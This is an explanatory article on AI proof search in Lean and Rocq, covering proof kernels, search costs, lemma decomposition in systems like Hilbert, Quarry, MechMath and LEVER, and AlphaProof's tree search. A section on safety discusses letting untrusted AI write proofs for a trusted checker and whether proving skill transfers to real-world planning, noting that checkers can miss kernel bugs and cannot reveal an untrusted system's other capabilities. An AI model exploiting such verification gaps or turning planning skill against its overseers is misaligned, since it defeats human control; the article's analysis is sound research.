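# Proof search as goal-directed planning and optimization

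## What proof search is and why its planning skill matters for safety

Proof search is the task of finding, by computer, a proof of a given mathematical statement. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) traces the first attempts to the 1950s, when Allen Newell and other AI pioneers wrote programs to prove theorems. It describes proving as a search for a path from known facts to the statement. Most paths never reach the statement, so a system that proves hard theorems has to pick promising directions and drop bad ones, as a planner does. AI systems now prove theorems that defeated mathematicians for more than a century. Some people who work on AI safety therefore ask whether a system that becomes very good at finding proofs also becomes good at planning for goals outside mathematics.

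### Formal proofs and the software that checks them

A formal proof includes the steps that a proof in a mathematics journal leaves for its readers to fill in, and it is written in a language so exact that a computer can check every step, down to the basic rules of logic. People write and check formal proofs with software called proof assistants. The most popular among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Its shared library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems, and a new proof may cite any of them, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

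Writing formal proofs by hand is slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labor and is about 500,000 lines long. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had produced in 11 days. An AI system that searches for formal proofs is called a prover. Some provers are specialized, meaning they were built only for this job, while others are general models that also write letters and computer programs.

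### A small theorem, step by step

The example below adapts one from *Tactics*, a Lean tutorial chapter. The symbol ∧ means "and". The theorem assumes that statements a and b are true and concludes that "a and b and a" is true.

```
theorem small (a b : Prop) (ha : a) (hb : b) : a ∧ b ∧ a := by
  constructor
  exact ha
  constructor
  exact hb
  exact ha
```

The first line is the statement, where `ha` and `hb` name the two assumptions. The five indented lines are the proof. Each is a tactic, a command that turns the current goal into zero or more simpler goals. `constructor` splits an "and" into its two halves, and `exact` closes a goal by supplying something that already proves it. As the proof runs, Lean keeps a proof state, which is the list of goals still to be proved, with the assumptions available for each. Here is how the list changes.

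| Tactic | Goals left afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | a ∧ b ∧ a |
| `constructor` | a; b ∧ a |
| `exact ha` | b ∧ a |
| `constructor` | b; a |
| `exact hb` | a |
| `exact ha` | none |

An empty list means that the proof is complete.

A prover can make two kinds of mistake here. If the second tactic had been `exact hb`, Lean would have returned an error at once, because `hb` proves b and the goal was a. The other kind of mistake produces no error. For example, the same tutorial chapter takes the goal 2 + 3 = 5, which Lean can settle by calculation, and applies a tactic that replaces the 3 with an arbitrary number x. The new goal, 2 + x = 5, can't be proved, because x could be any number. Lean doesn't indicate this, so a prover may spend a long time on the new goal before going back.

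Tactics are instructions for building a proof, which is a complete record of the logical steps. A small trusted part of Lean, called the kernel, accepts or rejects this record regardless of how it was produced. The tutorial also proves its version of the theorem with two tactics instead of five, and the resulting record is identical. According to Lean's reference manual, a faulty tactic can at worst cause a confusing error message, because the kernel would reject an incorrect proof.

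That guarantee assumes that the kernel has no bugs and that every proof goes through it. Both assumptions have failed. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a small specialized prover whose search found 12 invalid proofs that passed as valid because the software connecting the prover to Lean had skipped the kernel. In July 2026, a bug in the kernel itself let through an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) reports that a second, independently written checker also accepted it. Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a mathematical proof that its checking method cannot accept a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) adds that the compiler that turns con-leche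 into a running program could still have bugs, so Lean also includes a translation of con-leche into another programming language.

Even a perfect kernel establishes only that a proof proves the formal statement, so people must still check that the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It claims that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This fails because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, though no proof of it could pass the kernel. A mistaken statement that happens to be provable is more dangerous, because the kernel would accept its proof.

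### Easy to check, hard to find

Suppose a prover has 30 plausible tactics at each step and needs a proof 20 steps long. There are then 30²⁰ possible sequences of tactics, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹. A computer that tried a billion sequences every second would need around eleven trillion years to try them all, some 800 times the age of the universe. Checking one finished sequence takes 20 steps. The count is rough because many sequences fail at the first tactic, which makes the real search smaller, and a tactic can cite any theorem in Mathlib, which makes it much larger. But with any reasonable correction, finding a proof still takes far more work than checking one.

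Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the same point in general terms in *Provably safe systems*. A proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length allowed, while the time to check one grows only in proportion to its length. A complete checker for Metamath, another proof language, takes only 300 lines of code. Checking is fast even for very long proofs. Con-leche checked the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in three minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, according to the log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified the result the day after its release.

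Provers leave nearly all of the possibilities untried. The neural network in NanoProof proposes six tactics at a time. Six choices at each of 20 steps still give about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ sequences, but Kripner and Straka allowed the prover only 512 rounds of search per attempt in its final test. With 16 attempts at each problem, it proved 50.8% of a test set drawn from mathematical olympiads and undergraduate courses. Its success evidently depended mostly on good guesses about where to look.

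Breaking up the problem also helps. If a 20-step proof passes through a known halfway point, the prover can look for two 10-step proofs separately. The imaginary computer would then have 2 × 30¹⁰ sequences to check, about 1.2 × 10¹⁵, and would finish in two weeks. Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to improve provers by splitting a goal into natural subgoals. The saving depends on knowing the halfway point, and choosing it well is a large part of the difficulty.

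### Planning, optimization, world models and affordances

Planning is choosing a sequence of actions by working out in advance what each leads to. In proof search, the actions are tactics, and each leads to a new proof state. *Nazrin* (2026), a paper on a proof tool for Lean, groups theorem proving with board games and route planning because programs for all three explore a tree of choices.

Optimization is searching a space of possibilities for one that scores well on some measure. It does not require looking ahead. For example, a cook can optimize a soup by adjusting the salt in each batch until guests are satisfied, without planning past the next batch. Training a prover is also optimization. In NanoProof, a finished proof earns a higher reward when its longest branch has fewer steps, and training adjusts the network to find such proofs more often.

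A world model is a representation that predicts what follows from an action in a given environment. The environment can be very small, such as a single proof. Some provers write out an entire proof before Lean checks any of it, so they must predict how each tactic will change the proof state. Kripner and Straka call that ability a "world model". Their own prover needs it less because it runs each tactic in Lean and reads the resulting goals. In the dispute about safety, the term covers far more, such as predicting how a colleague will respond to a certain email or how changing a setting will affect a server.

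An affordance is an action available to a system, such as sending a message or running a program. During a search, NanoProof's only affordance is proposing a tactic of at most 24 tokens (words or pieces of words), which Lean executes. An office worker or AI agent with a laptop has many more affordances.

### Why safety researchers care

Some proposals for controlling powerful AI depend on a very strong prover. Tegmark and Omohundro want computer chips, DNA-synthesis machines and other sensitive equipment to run only programs that carry a formal proof of meeting a safety specification. An untrusted AI could write both the program and the proof, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on the motives behind it. People would control the specification, and the AI would play no part in writing the checker. The related framework of guaranteed safe AI adds a formal model of the world, so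 that the proofs can cover a system's effects on its surroundings. Proof assistants are routinely used for proofs about software, and Lean's tutorial *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* treats verifying a system and verifying a piece of mathematics as much the same activity. Human experts have proved an operating-system kernel correct, but it took what Tegmark and Omohundro call "gargantuan effort". Their scheme would need such proofs quickly and for a large part of the world's infrastructure, which a weak prover could not supply. But the checker examines only the proofs, so if the untrusted system that writes them is also a capable planner, the checker would not show what else it could do.

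### The argument and the reply

The case for concern has three steps.

1. Proving hard theorems requires long-horizon planning. A strong prover sets subgoals many steps ahead, decides where to spend its computation and abandons lines that fail.
2. The skill of planning is general. Setting subgoals and abandoning failed lines are useful in any task with many steps, whatever its subject.
3. A strong prover's planning skill could therefore serve goals in the real world.

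The first step combines an uncontroversial claim about mathematics, that blind trial is hopeless for long proofs, with a further claim about how provers work, that they plan by working out consequences in advance rather than following a trained instinct for the next tactic. The second step is that this training transfers, meaning that it improves performance on other kinds of tasks. Experimenters can test this by checking whether a system trained only to prove theorems also gets better at, for example, scheduling deliveries. The third step is about what the planning skill makes possible. It does not require the prover to want anything, since a person who puts the system to a new use could supply the goals.

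The reply is that planning in a fixed formal game gives a system neither a world model nor affordances. Lean's own presentation slides (2026) compare tactics to moves in a game, and the comparison is close. Lean's rules determine which moves are legal and what each one does, the kernel determines what counts as a win, and nothing outside the game changes either. A system could master this game without knowing how a bank responds to a forged letter, and it could not send the letter if its only outputs were tactics. People who give this reply can accept the first step and much of the second. They deny that the third follows, because a planner must be able to predict the results of its actions and carry them out, and they think success at proving provides these abilities only inside the game.

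The reply is only about what a system gains from proving theorems. A particular prover may have learned other things from other training, or its operators may have connected it to tools, and this matters more for a general prover than for a specialized one like NanoProof. Defenders of the argument can also point to the word "could" in the third step. On their reading, a prover with no model of the world and no way to act in it still has a skill that somebody might later combine with both.

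## Proof search as a planning problem with subgoals

Researchers describe many planning tasks as decision processes, which have states, actions, a transition rule that determines what follows each action, and a reward that measures success. In proof search, the states are proof states and the actions are tactics. The proof assistant computes each transition deterministically, so the same tactic applied to the same goal produces the same subgoals. The reward depends on finishing the proof.

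For NanoProof, Kripner and Straka set the reward to −d, where d is the depth of the finished proof tree, meaning the number of tactics on its longest branch. In the five-tactic proof of "a and b and a" from the previous section, the longest branch uses `constructor` twice and `exact` once, so the reward is −3.

In a textbook decision process, such as choosing a route through a city, each action leads to a single next state. A tactic can leave several goals, and NanoProof treats each as a separate state and must prove them all. This saves effort because a failed attempt at one goal doesn't affect the others, but it requires the goals to be independent. Suppose a theorem states that some even number is greater than 3, and the prover postpones choosing the number. The two remaining goals, "x is even" and "x is greater than 3", aren't independent because they share the unknown x. Choosing x =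 5 would satisfy the second but make the first false.

### The AND/OR graph and the cost of a goal

A goal usually has several possible decompositions into subgoals, and the prover must prove every subgoal of at least one of them. An AND/OR graph represents these alternatives. A decomposition can be a tactic that splits the goal in two, or something larger, such as a list of lemmas with an argument that they imply the goal. A complete direct proof is also a decomposition, with no subgoals.

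The graph yields a rule for what a goal costs. Let V(g) be the cost-to-go of goal g, which is the expected cost still to be paid to finish it. If writing decomposition d costs c(d), and d has subgoals h₁ to hₙ, then

```
V(g) = minimum over all d of [ c(d) + V(h₁) + … + V(hₙ) ]
```

A decomposition takes the computation needed to write it plus the computation needed to prove each of its subgoals, and a goal takes as much computation as the decomposition that needs the least. For example, suppose a prover estimates that proving a goal g directly would take 12 units of computation. It could instead use 1 unit to write a decomposition into two lemmas, which it estimates would take 3 and 5 units to prove. The decomposition takes 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 units, which is less than 12, so V(g) is 9.

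NanoProof's reward instead uses depth, which depends only on the longest branch. If the same numbers were branch lengths, the decomposition would count as 1 + 5 = 6. The two rules can rank plans differently. A decomposition into three lemmas of 4 each comes to 13 under the sum, which is worse than the direct proof, but only 5 under the depth rule, which is better than either alternative. The sum is suitable when total computation matters, and the depth rule when the prover can work on every lemma at once and the aim is to finish early.

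The diagram is a graph, not a tree, because the same lemma can appear in several decompositions. It can also contain loops, so if the proof of a lemma leads back to the original goal, the prover can loop forever. NanoProof therefore discards any tactic that produces a goal already on the path above it. In one representative run, this removed 18% of the tactics that Lean had accepted.

A decomposition reduces the search most when it divides the proof evenly. In the previous section's 20-step search, with 30 tactics to choose from at each step, a lemma at step 15 would leave 30¹⁵ + 30⁵ sequences to check, about 12 million times as many as a lemma at the halfway point. *Planning to Hammer* (Zhang, Di and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. With b choices at each step, r independent subgoals that share L steps equally take on the order of r × b^(L/r) attempts, and any unequal division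 takes more. The hardest lemma accounts for most of the attempts, so a good plan keeps its hardest lemma fairly easy.

### Writing the plan before the proof

In *The Use of Explicit Plans to Guide Inductive Proofs* (1988), Alan Bundy proposed planning a proof before carrying it out. He gave each tactic a description of the goals it suits and the effect it has on them. A planning program could chain these descriptions into an outline, then run the tactics. If a tactic failed, its description could help explain why. Bundy's plans were for known families of proofs, such as proofs by induction. Current provers get their outlines from general-purpose language models, which can propose lemmas that nobody listed in advance.

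Hilbert, a system from the University of California San Diego and Apple, is a clear example. Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *HILBERT*, start from a gap between two kinds of model. General models could solve about 83% of the problems in PutnamBench, a collection from an undergraduate competition, when they answered in ordinary mathematical language. The best publicly available specialized prover could formally prove only 13%. Hilbert combines the two kinds. It first gives the specialized prover four attempts at the whole theorem. If they all fail, it goes through these steps:

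1. Retrieve known results. The general model writes up to five search queries, a search engine returns the five closest matches in Mathlib for each, and the model keeps the relevant ones.
2. Sketch the proof with gaps. The model writes a proof in ordinary language and turns it into a Lean outline. Each intermediate claim has the placeholder `sorry` where its proof should be. Lean checks that the theorem would follow if the gaps were filled.
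3. Extract each gap as a theorem. The model restates every claim as a separate theorem, with the assumptions it needs.
4. Reassemble the outline. The model replaces each placeholder with a reference to the matching theorem, and Lean checks the result before anyone has proved the pieces.
5. Prove each piece or split it again. The specialized prover gets four attempts. If they fail, the general model judges whether the claim is true. A false claim sends Hilbert back to the sketch. For a true one, the general model tries to write a short proof itself, and if that fails too, Hilbert splits the claim by the same procedure, up to five levels deep.

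Once every piece has a proof, Hilbert joins the pieces into one file. For example, a 2002 competition problem asks for the positive whole number n that makes 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n a whole number. The largest version of DeepSeek's specialized prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, failed on it more than 8,000 times, while Hilbert needed only one layer of decomposition. The sketch below is a simplified version of Hilbert's.

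```
theorem find_n (n : ℕ) (pos : 0 < n)
    (whole : (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n : ℚ).den = 1) : n = 42 := by
  have fraction : (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n : ℚ)
      = (41*n + 42) / (42*n) := by sorry
  have divides : 42*n ∣ 41*n + 42 := by sorry
  have quotient : ∀ k : ℕ, 41*n + 42 = k * (42*n) → k = 1 := by sorry
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := divides
  have k_one : k = 1 := quotient k (by linarith)
  subst k_one
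  omega
```

The first gap adds up the fractions. The second shows that the total's denominator, 42n, divides its numerator, 41n + 42, because the total is a whole number. The third shows that the quotient must be 1, because twice 42n is larger than 41n + 42. The last four lines combine these facts to get 42n = 41n + 42, so n = 42.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 uses decomposition during training. A general model split hard theorems into lemmas, a smaller prover proved them, and the assembled proofs became training examples for a model that writes whole proofs on its own. *Gödel's Poetry* (Davis, 2025) describes an open-source system of the same name that resembles Hilbert but allows 20 levels of splitting. If a branch gets too deep, the system returns to an earlier goal and requests a different decomposition.

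Hilbert's subgoals come from a plan made in advance, whereas those in *MechMath* (Qiu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) come from the errors in a failed proof. The model first writes a complete proof and corrects it for a few rounds. If errors remain, a program replaces the innermost faulty block with `sorry` and runs Lean again, repeating this until only the gaps remain to be proved. Each gap becomes a subgoal. On two benchmarks, this kept an average of 71% to 75% of the lines in the failed proofs.

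Quarry, the system in *Planning to Hammer*, compares several plans before it follows one. It works in Rocq, a proof assistant often used to verify software. It calls finishing off small goals "hammering", after CoqHammer, a tool that passes a goal to older automatic provers. When the hammer fails on a goal, a language model proposes up to eight plans for breaking the goal into lemmas. Rocq rejects the plans whose lemmas would not imply the goal. Quarry then uses a simple formula to estimate the difficulty of each remaining lemma from 28 features, such as the length of the goal and the number of assumptions. It chooses the plan whose hardest lemma has the lowest score, and by default it tries no other plan for that goal.

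### How much decomposition adds

The table compares results with and without decomposition. NanoProof proved 50.8% of the 244 problems in the MiniF2F test set. An attempt is one complete proof written from scratch, unless the table mentions corrections.

| System and test | Without decomposition | With decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Hilbert with Goedel-Prover-V2, miniF2F | 74.6% in 4 attempts; 92.2% in 8,192 | 99.2%, using at most 11,300 model calls per problem |
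| Hilbert with the small DeepSeek-Prover-V2, miniF2F | 61.3% in 4 attempts; 75.0% in 8,192 | 98.4% |
| Hilbert with Goedel-Prover-V2, PutnamBench | 13.4% in 184 attempts with corrections | 55.9% in one run; 70.0% with repeated runs |
| Gödel's Poetry, miniF2F | 90.4% in 32 attempts with corrections | not fully measured |
| Quarry, three Rocq test sets, 10 minutes per theorem | 45%, 31% and 2% | 55%, 52% and 16% |
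| MechMath, four problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, 128 model calls each | 0 with fresh attempts; 3 with repeated corrections | 4 |

One experiment varied how many levels deep Hilbert could split a goal. Hilbert proved 75% of miniF2F with no splitting and 98.4% with two levels. But the version with no splitting was just the specialized prover with four attempts. The same prover reaches 92.2% with 8,192 attempts, so most of the gain on this test could also come from more computation. More computation doesn't explain the gain for the small DeepSeek prover, which reached only 75.0% with 8,192 attempts, or the gain on PutnamBench.

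Hilbert also adds a second, more capable model, which may explain more of the gain than the splitting does. When Varambally and colleagues replaced Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the general model, but kept the same procedure for splitting goals, the score on PutnamBench fell to 13.3%, about the same as the specialized prover alone. In 87% of its failures, gpt-oss-120b did not write a usable sketch, compared with 27% for Gemini, which more often got stuck while proving the pieces. Hilbert's planning skill therefore came mostly from a general model that had learned much besides theorem proving, so its success is weak evidence that training on proofs is enough to produce such a skill.

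Zhang and colleagues ran a more even comparison. The one-pass figures in the table come from asking GPT-5.2 for a complete proof, and Quarry used the same model and time limit. But Quarry also had the hammer, and decomposition helped little without it to prove the subgoals. Without the hammer, Quarry proved 41%, 23% and 9% of the theorems in the three test sets, which is worse than one-pass proving on the first two. On the third and hardest, it still did better than one-pass proving, but it proved only five theorems against one.

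In other ablations, Quarry proved 38 of the 100 theorems in the first test set with one proposed plan per goal, 51 with eight unranked plans, and 55 with eight ranked plans. So most of the improvement came from having several plans and discarding those that Rocq rejected. Ranking plans by their hardest lemma worked slightly better than ranking them by the sum of their lemmas' difficulties, and clearly better than ranking them by the average. This makes sense when the tool that proves the lemmas has a hard limit, because a single lemma beyond that limit makes the plan fail, however easy the others are.

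For one theorem in that study, GPT-5.2 outlined the proof correctly but failed to fill in the steps. The theorem states that, under certain conditions, removing a point from a network leaves the largest number of connections at any point unchanged. All eight of GPT-5.2's attempts at a complete proof had the same outline as the human proof, which shows that the new maximum is at most the old one, then that it is at least the old one. All eight failed because they cited lemmas that didn't exist. Quarry turned a similar outline into a tree of 12 goals and proved them. The outline may have required little foresight, because proving an equality through two inequalities is a standard technique that a model can learn by example.

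Decomposition played a smaller role in MechMath's ablation. Writing new proofs from scratch solved none of the four problems, but repeatedly correcting the same proof solved three. Adding decomposition solved the fourth and, on the most expensive problem that both methods solved, reduced the cost from $55.70 to $19.90. Four problems are too few to measure the size of the effect. In the full competition, MechMath solved 11 of the 12 problems, while its underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved none in 32 direct attempts.

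The plans in these studies are mostly short. The 116 theorems that Quarry proved needed an average of 1.72 lemmas each, although one needed 25. Hilbert got nearly all of its gain on miniF2F from two levels of splitting. A prover could therefore do very well on these tests without planning far ahead. PutnamBench probably requires more planning, since Hilbert's proofs there averaged 1,454 lines.

### False lemmas, useless lemmas and endless splitting

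A sketch can pass every check that Lean makes and still contain a false lemma. MechMath produced one while trying to prove that y(π − y)/π is at most sin y for y between 0 and π/2, which is true. A standard result says that 2y/π is at most sin y, so the model used 2y/π as an intermediate bound and left a gap for the proof that y(π − y)/π is at most 2y/π. At y = 0.5, however, the left side is about 0.42 and the right side about 0.32. Apart from y = 0, the claim holds only when y is at least π − 2, or about 1.14. Lean accepted the sketch because the conclusion would follow if the gap could be filled.

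The kernel would never accept a proof of this lemma, so trying to prove it would waste work but could not produce a false theorem. MechMath avoided that waste because a language model tested the claim at y = 0.5 and sent the prover back to the main proof. Qiu and colleagues report such logical errors in 1.2% of subgoals for the 2025 Putnam problems and 7.1% for the ProverBench problems, counting only the errors that the model detected. A lemma can also be false for a purely technical reason. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a correct idea about subtraction can become a false statement if a model formalizes it without accounting for this.

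Other lemmas are true but don't help. Davis gives an example in which GPT-5 splits the theorem that there are infinitely many primes into five lemmas. The first two are both the obvious fact that the primes up to n have a product, and the fifth repeats the theorem. Only the third and fourth contain the mathematics: if P is the product, then P + 1 has a prime divisor, and that divisor must be larger than n. Checking that the lemmas imply the theorem can't expose the problem with the fifth, because every statement implies itself. Quarry rejects a plan if one of its lemmas is written exactly like the goal, but it would not reject a reworded copy.

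Tactics can be unhelpful in the same way. *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* (Sun, Shi et al., 2026) describes a proof about a list of items stored one after another in memory, starting from some position. The model fixed the starting position and then began an induction on the list. Rocq accepted both steps, but the induction hypothesis was useless because it covered only the original position, and the list starts at a later position once the first item is removed. Beginning the induction before fixing the position solves this problem. The paper's prover uses a language model to review risky steps like this one even when Rocq accepts them. With this review and a new method of looking up lemmas, it proved 22.6% more theorems than the previous best system with the same number of model calls.

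Splitting can also go on forever. MechMath can turn any failed proof into gaps, and any failed attempt at a gap into more gaps. If a subgoal produces a copy of itself, MechMath counts this as no progress and tries to prove the subgoal directly again. After enough repetitions, it gives up on the theorem. This rule would not catch a series of lemmas that differ slightly each time, so Hilbert, Quarry and Gödel's Poetry also limit the depth of splitting. A prover with a depth limit may miss a proof that needed one more level.

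Some proofs have no natural place to split. A long series of rewriting steps, each depending on the one before, may contain no intermediate statement easier to prove than the goal. Zhang and colleagues found that such proofs were Quarry's main remaining weakness.

### Why inventing a lemma is harder than choosing the next tactic

Most tactics derive their subgoals from the current goal. In Lean, for example, `constructor` splits the goal "a and b" into the subgoals "a" and "b". A lemma, however, can be any statement that the language can express, including one about objects that the theorem never mentions. To prove that there are infinitely many primes, for instance, somebody has to think of using the product of the primes up to n, which isn't in the theorem. Adding a lemma is therefore an action in the decision process with unlimited variations.

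The logician Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that lemmas are, in one sense, unnecessary. In basic first-order logic, any theorem that can be proved with lemmas can also be proved without them, using only formulas that come from parts of the theorem. A prover could therefore limit its search to those formulas. But removing the lemmas can make a proof so much longer that no computer could write it down, so proving such theorems in practice requires a source of lemmas.

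A lemma must also be easier to prove than the goal and make the goal easier to prove. The goal itself, used as a lemma, meets only the second requirement, and 1 = 1 meets only the first. Lean checks whether the goal follows from the lemma, but the only way to find out whether the lemma is provable is to prove it, which may take hours, whereas a bad tactic often produces an error at once. To choose a lemma well, a prover has to estimate how difficult two searches will be before starting either. This is much closer to planning than picking a tactic that usually suits goals of a certain shape is.

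Sometimes the best lemma is a stronger claim than the goal. MechMath had to prove that any number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. Its first attempt set up the induction so that the hypothesis couldn't supply a fact it needed about a smaller factor, and repairing individual steps couldn't fix that. It then restarted with a broader statement, that the result holds for every number m up to a limit n, and used induction on n. This statement covers more cases, but so does its induction hypothesis, so each step can use more facts. After that change, the only gap left was a small one in the main step, where MechMath still had to show that a certain factor is greater than zero.

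## How provers divide their effort and abandon failing lines

A prover can only estimate how hard a goal is, and it revises the estimate as it works. Much of its computation goes to attempts that never appear in the finished proof, so its success depends heavily on how it divides computation among attempts and how soon it abandons the failing ones.

### Tree search

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaProof, a specialized prover from Google DeepMind. Its search method comes from AlphaZero, the company's program for chess, shogi and Go. A neural network reads a goal and produces a list of promising tactics and an estimate of how many tactics the proof still needs. A search program uses these outputs in a cycle known as Monte Carlo tree search:

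1. Selection. Starting from the theorem, the program follows the highest-scoring tactic at each goal until it reaches a goal that it hasn't explored.
2. Expansion. The network proposes tactics for that goal, and Lean runs them. The program discards tactics that cause errors and merges those that lead to the same proof state.
3. Evaluation. The network estimates how many tactics the goal still needs.
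4. Backing up. The program passes this estimate back along the path to the theorem and updates the value and visit count of every tactic on the way.

The score in the selection step has two parts:

```
score = Q + c × P × √N / (n + 1)
```

Q is the value of the tactic, which is higher when the rest of the proof looks shorter. The second part is an exploration bonus. P is the prior probability that the network gives the tactic, N is the number of visits to all tactics at this goal, and n is the number of visits to this one. The bonus is large for a tactic with a high prior probability and few visits, and it shrinks with each visit to that tactic. In AlphaProof, c grows slowly as visits accumulate, but the example below keeps it at 1. AlphaProof calculates Q by raising a discount factor to the number of tactics needed after the first. With a factor of 0.9, a proof that needs six tactics has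 a value of 0.9⁵, or 0.590.

Suppose the program has visited a goal's three tactics 25 times in total.

| Tactic | Prior | Visits | Tactics needed (estimate) | Value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 16 | 8 | 0.478 | 0.147 | 0.625 |
| B | 0.3 | 8 | 6 | 0.590 | 0.167 | 0.757 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 9 | 0.430 | 0.500 | 0.930 |

The program selects C, which has the lowest value, because it has tried C only once. It expands the goal that C leads to, and the network now estimates that a proof through C needs 13 tactics. Averaging this with the earlier estimate of 9 gives 11, so C's value falls to 0.349. The extra visit also lowers C's bonus to 0.340. C's new score is 0.689, so the program turns to B, which scores 0.760. The program has not ruled C out, and if later estimates for B are worse, C's score can become the highest again.

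When a tactic splits a goal into several subgoals, AlphaProof favors the subgoal that looks hardest. All of them need proofs, so if one is impossible, work on the others is wasted. AlphaProof also generates more tactics at goals it visits often, since the first list may not have included the right one. Duplicate proposals left 32% of goals with fewer tactics to try in a representative run of NanoProof, whose search closely follows AlphaProof's. Kripner and Straka found that forcing the proposals to begin differently raised NanoProof's success rate by two percentage points when search was limited to 16 rounds.

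*Aristotle* (2025), a paper from the AI company Harmonic, describes a prover that uses a similar selection rule and also works on the hardest subgoal first. When two routes lead to the same proof state, the prover explores that state only once. Its network is a large language model that can reason in ordinary language before proposing a tactic, and it spends longer on some goals than on others. Aristotle proved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

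These systems do plan, in that they work out what each tactic leads to before choosing one. But the skill is divided between a network that learned from proofs and a search program that engineers wrote. Training also reduces the amount of search needed. By the end of its main training, AlphaProof solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 rounds of search, a rate earlier versions couldn't reach with far more. Hubert and colleagues conclude that the network had learned effective proof strategies. Some of a strong prover's apparent foresight therefore comes from the network's learned guesses about what to try, which the search then corrects.

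### Practicing on easier problems

When a long search fails, AlphaProof can train on variants of the problem instead. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of them, such as special cases, generalizations and possible lemmas. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove them alongside the original, and trains its network on the successes. Once it proves the original, it stops working on the variants.

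The table shows the effect on two test sets, one with 258 non-geometry problems from past Olympiads and one with 189 problems from PutnamBench. The amounts are averages per problem, and a TPU is one of Google's AI chips.

| Method and computation | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
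| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The training used at least 100 times as much computation as the longest search in the table, so the figures don't show how well search alone would do with the same amount of computation. AlphaProof needed two to three days of this training for each of the three problems it proved from the 2024 Olympiad. Aristotle uses a related method, retraining on records of its own failed attempts. This let it solve some difficult problems that it couldn't solve with the same amount of search and no retraining.

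None of the variants has to appear in the final proof, so practicing on them is worth the computation only if it makes the later search easier.

### Counting only the costs still to come

In the previous section's example, a prover chose a route with a sketch (1 unit of computation) and two lemmas (3 and 5 units) over a direct proof that would take 12.

Suppose the prover has finished the sketch and the first lemma, which took 1 and 3 units of effort, and the second lemma now looks like it will take 9 units instead of 5. The prover should continue, because this route needs 9 more units and the direct proof would need 12. The 4 units already used bring the route's total to 13, more than the direct proof, but they don't affect the choice because they can't be recovered. If the second lemma looked like it would take 15 units, the prover should switch, even though that would abandon a finished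 lemma.

The order of work also matters. If the prover had discovered the second lemma's difficulty before starting the first, it would have had 3 + 9 = 12 units of work left, the same as for the direct proof. This is a reason to begin with the hardest subgoal, since discovering a difficulty is more useful while the alternatives would still take a similar amount of work.

*LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a prover that makes this comparison in dollars. A general language model writes decompositions in Lean and predicts the cost of proving each open lemma. LEVER combines these predictions over an AND/OR graph, counting money already spent as zero, to calculate the cost-to-go. It always works on the route where the cost-to-go is lowest.

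A language model asked twice to decompose a goal can produce two different plans, and the second may take less effort to complete. LEVER can therefore "redraw" a goal by requesting a new decomposition when the current one looks like it will take too much effort. Because its predictions are rough, it redraws only when the remaining effort for the current plan is more than 1.85 times the estimated effort for a fresh one. Jain and colleagues obtained this factor by decomposing the same goals six times each and measuring how much the required effort varied.

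LEVER learns from what it has paid. It estimates the cost of a fresh decomposition by averaging the model's original prediction with the costs of the decompositions drawn so far, using logarithms so that one very expensive attempt doesn't dominate:

```
log(estimate) = [ n × log(prediction) + log(v₁) + … + log(vₖ) ] / (n + k)
```

Here v₁ to vₖ are the costs of the k decompositions, and n is the number of attempts the prediction counts as. If n is 1, a prediction of $0.10 followed by an attempt that costs $0.40 gives a new estimate of $0.20. An attempt that fails completely has no final cost to include, so LEVER multiplies the estimate by 1.85 instead.

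A 1972 Putnam problem illustrates the rule. The model predicted that the theorem would cost $0.72 to prove. The first decomposition left three lemmas with a predicted total of $1.54, above the limit of 1.85 × $0.72 = $1.33, so LEVER rejected the plan before working on any of them. The second decomposition left two lemmas with a predicted total of $0.91, and LEVER proved both. The full run cost $1.75, well above the original prediction. Such underestimates are common, and in a test the cost predictions were too low by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

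Jain and colleagues compared LEVER with the PutnamBench leaderboard's best agent, which keeps the whole proof in one long conversation. Both used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and could spend up to $3 on each of 80 problems.

| | LEVER | Single-conversation agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 96.3% | 80.0% |
| Average cost, with unsolved problems counted as $3 | $0.95 | $1.44 |
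| Text read by the model, per problem | 17.9 million tokens | 42.0 million tokens |
| Text written by the model, per problem | 0.62 million tokens | 0.36 million tokens |

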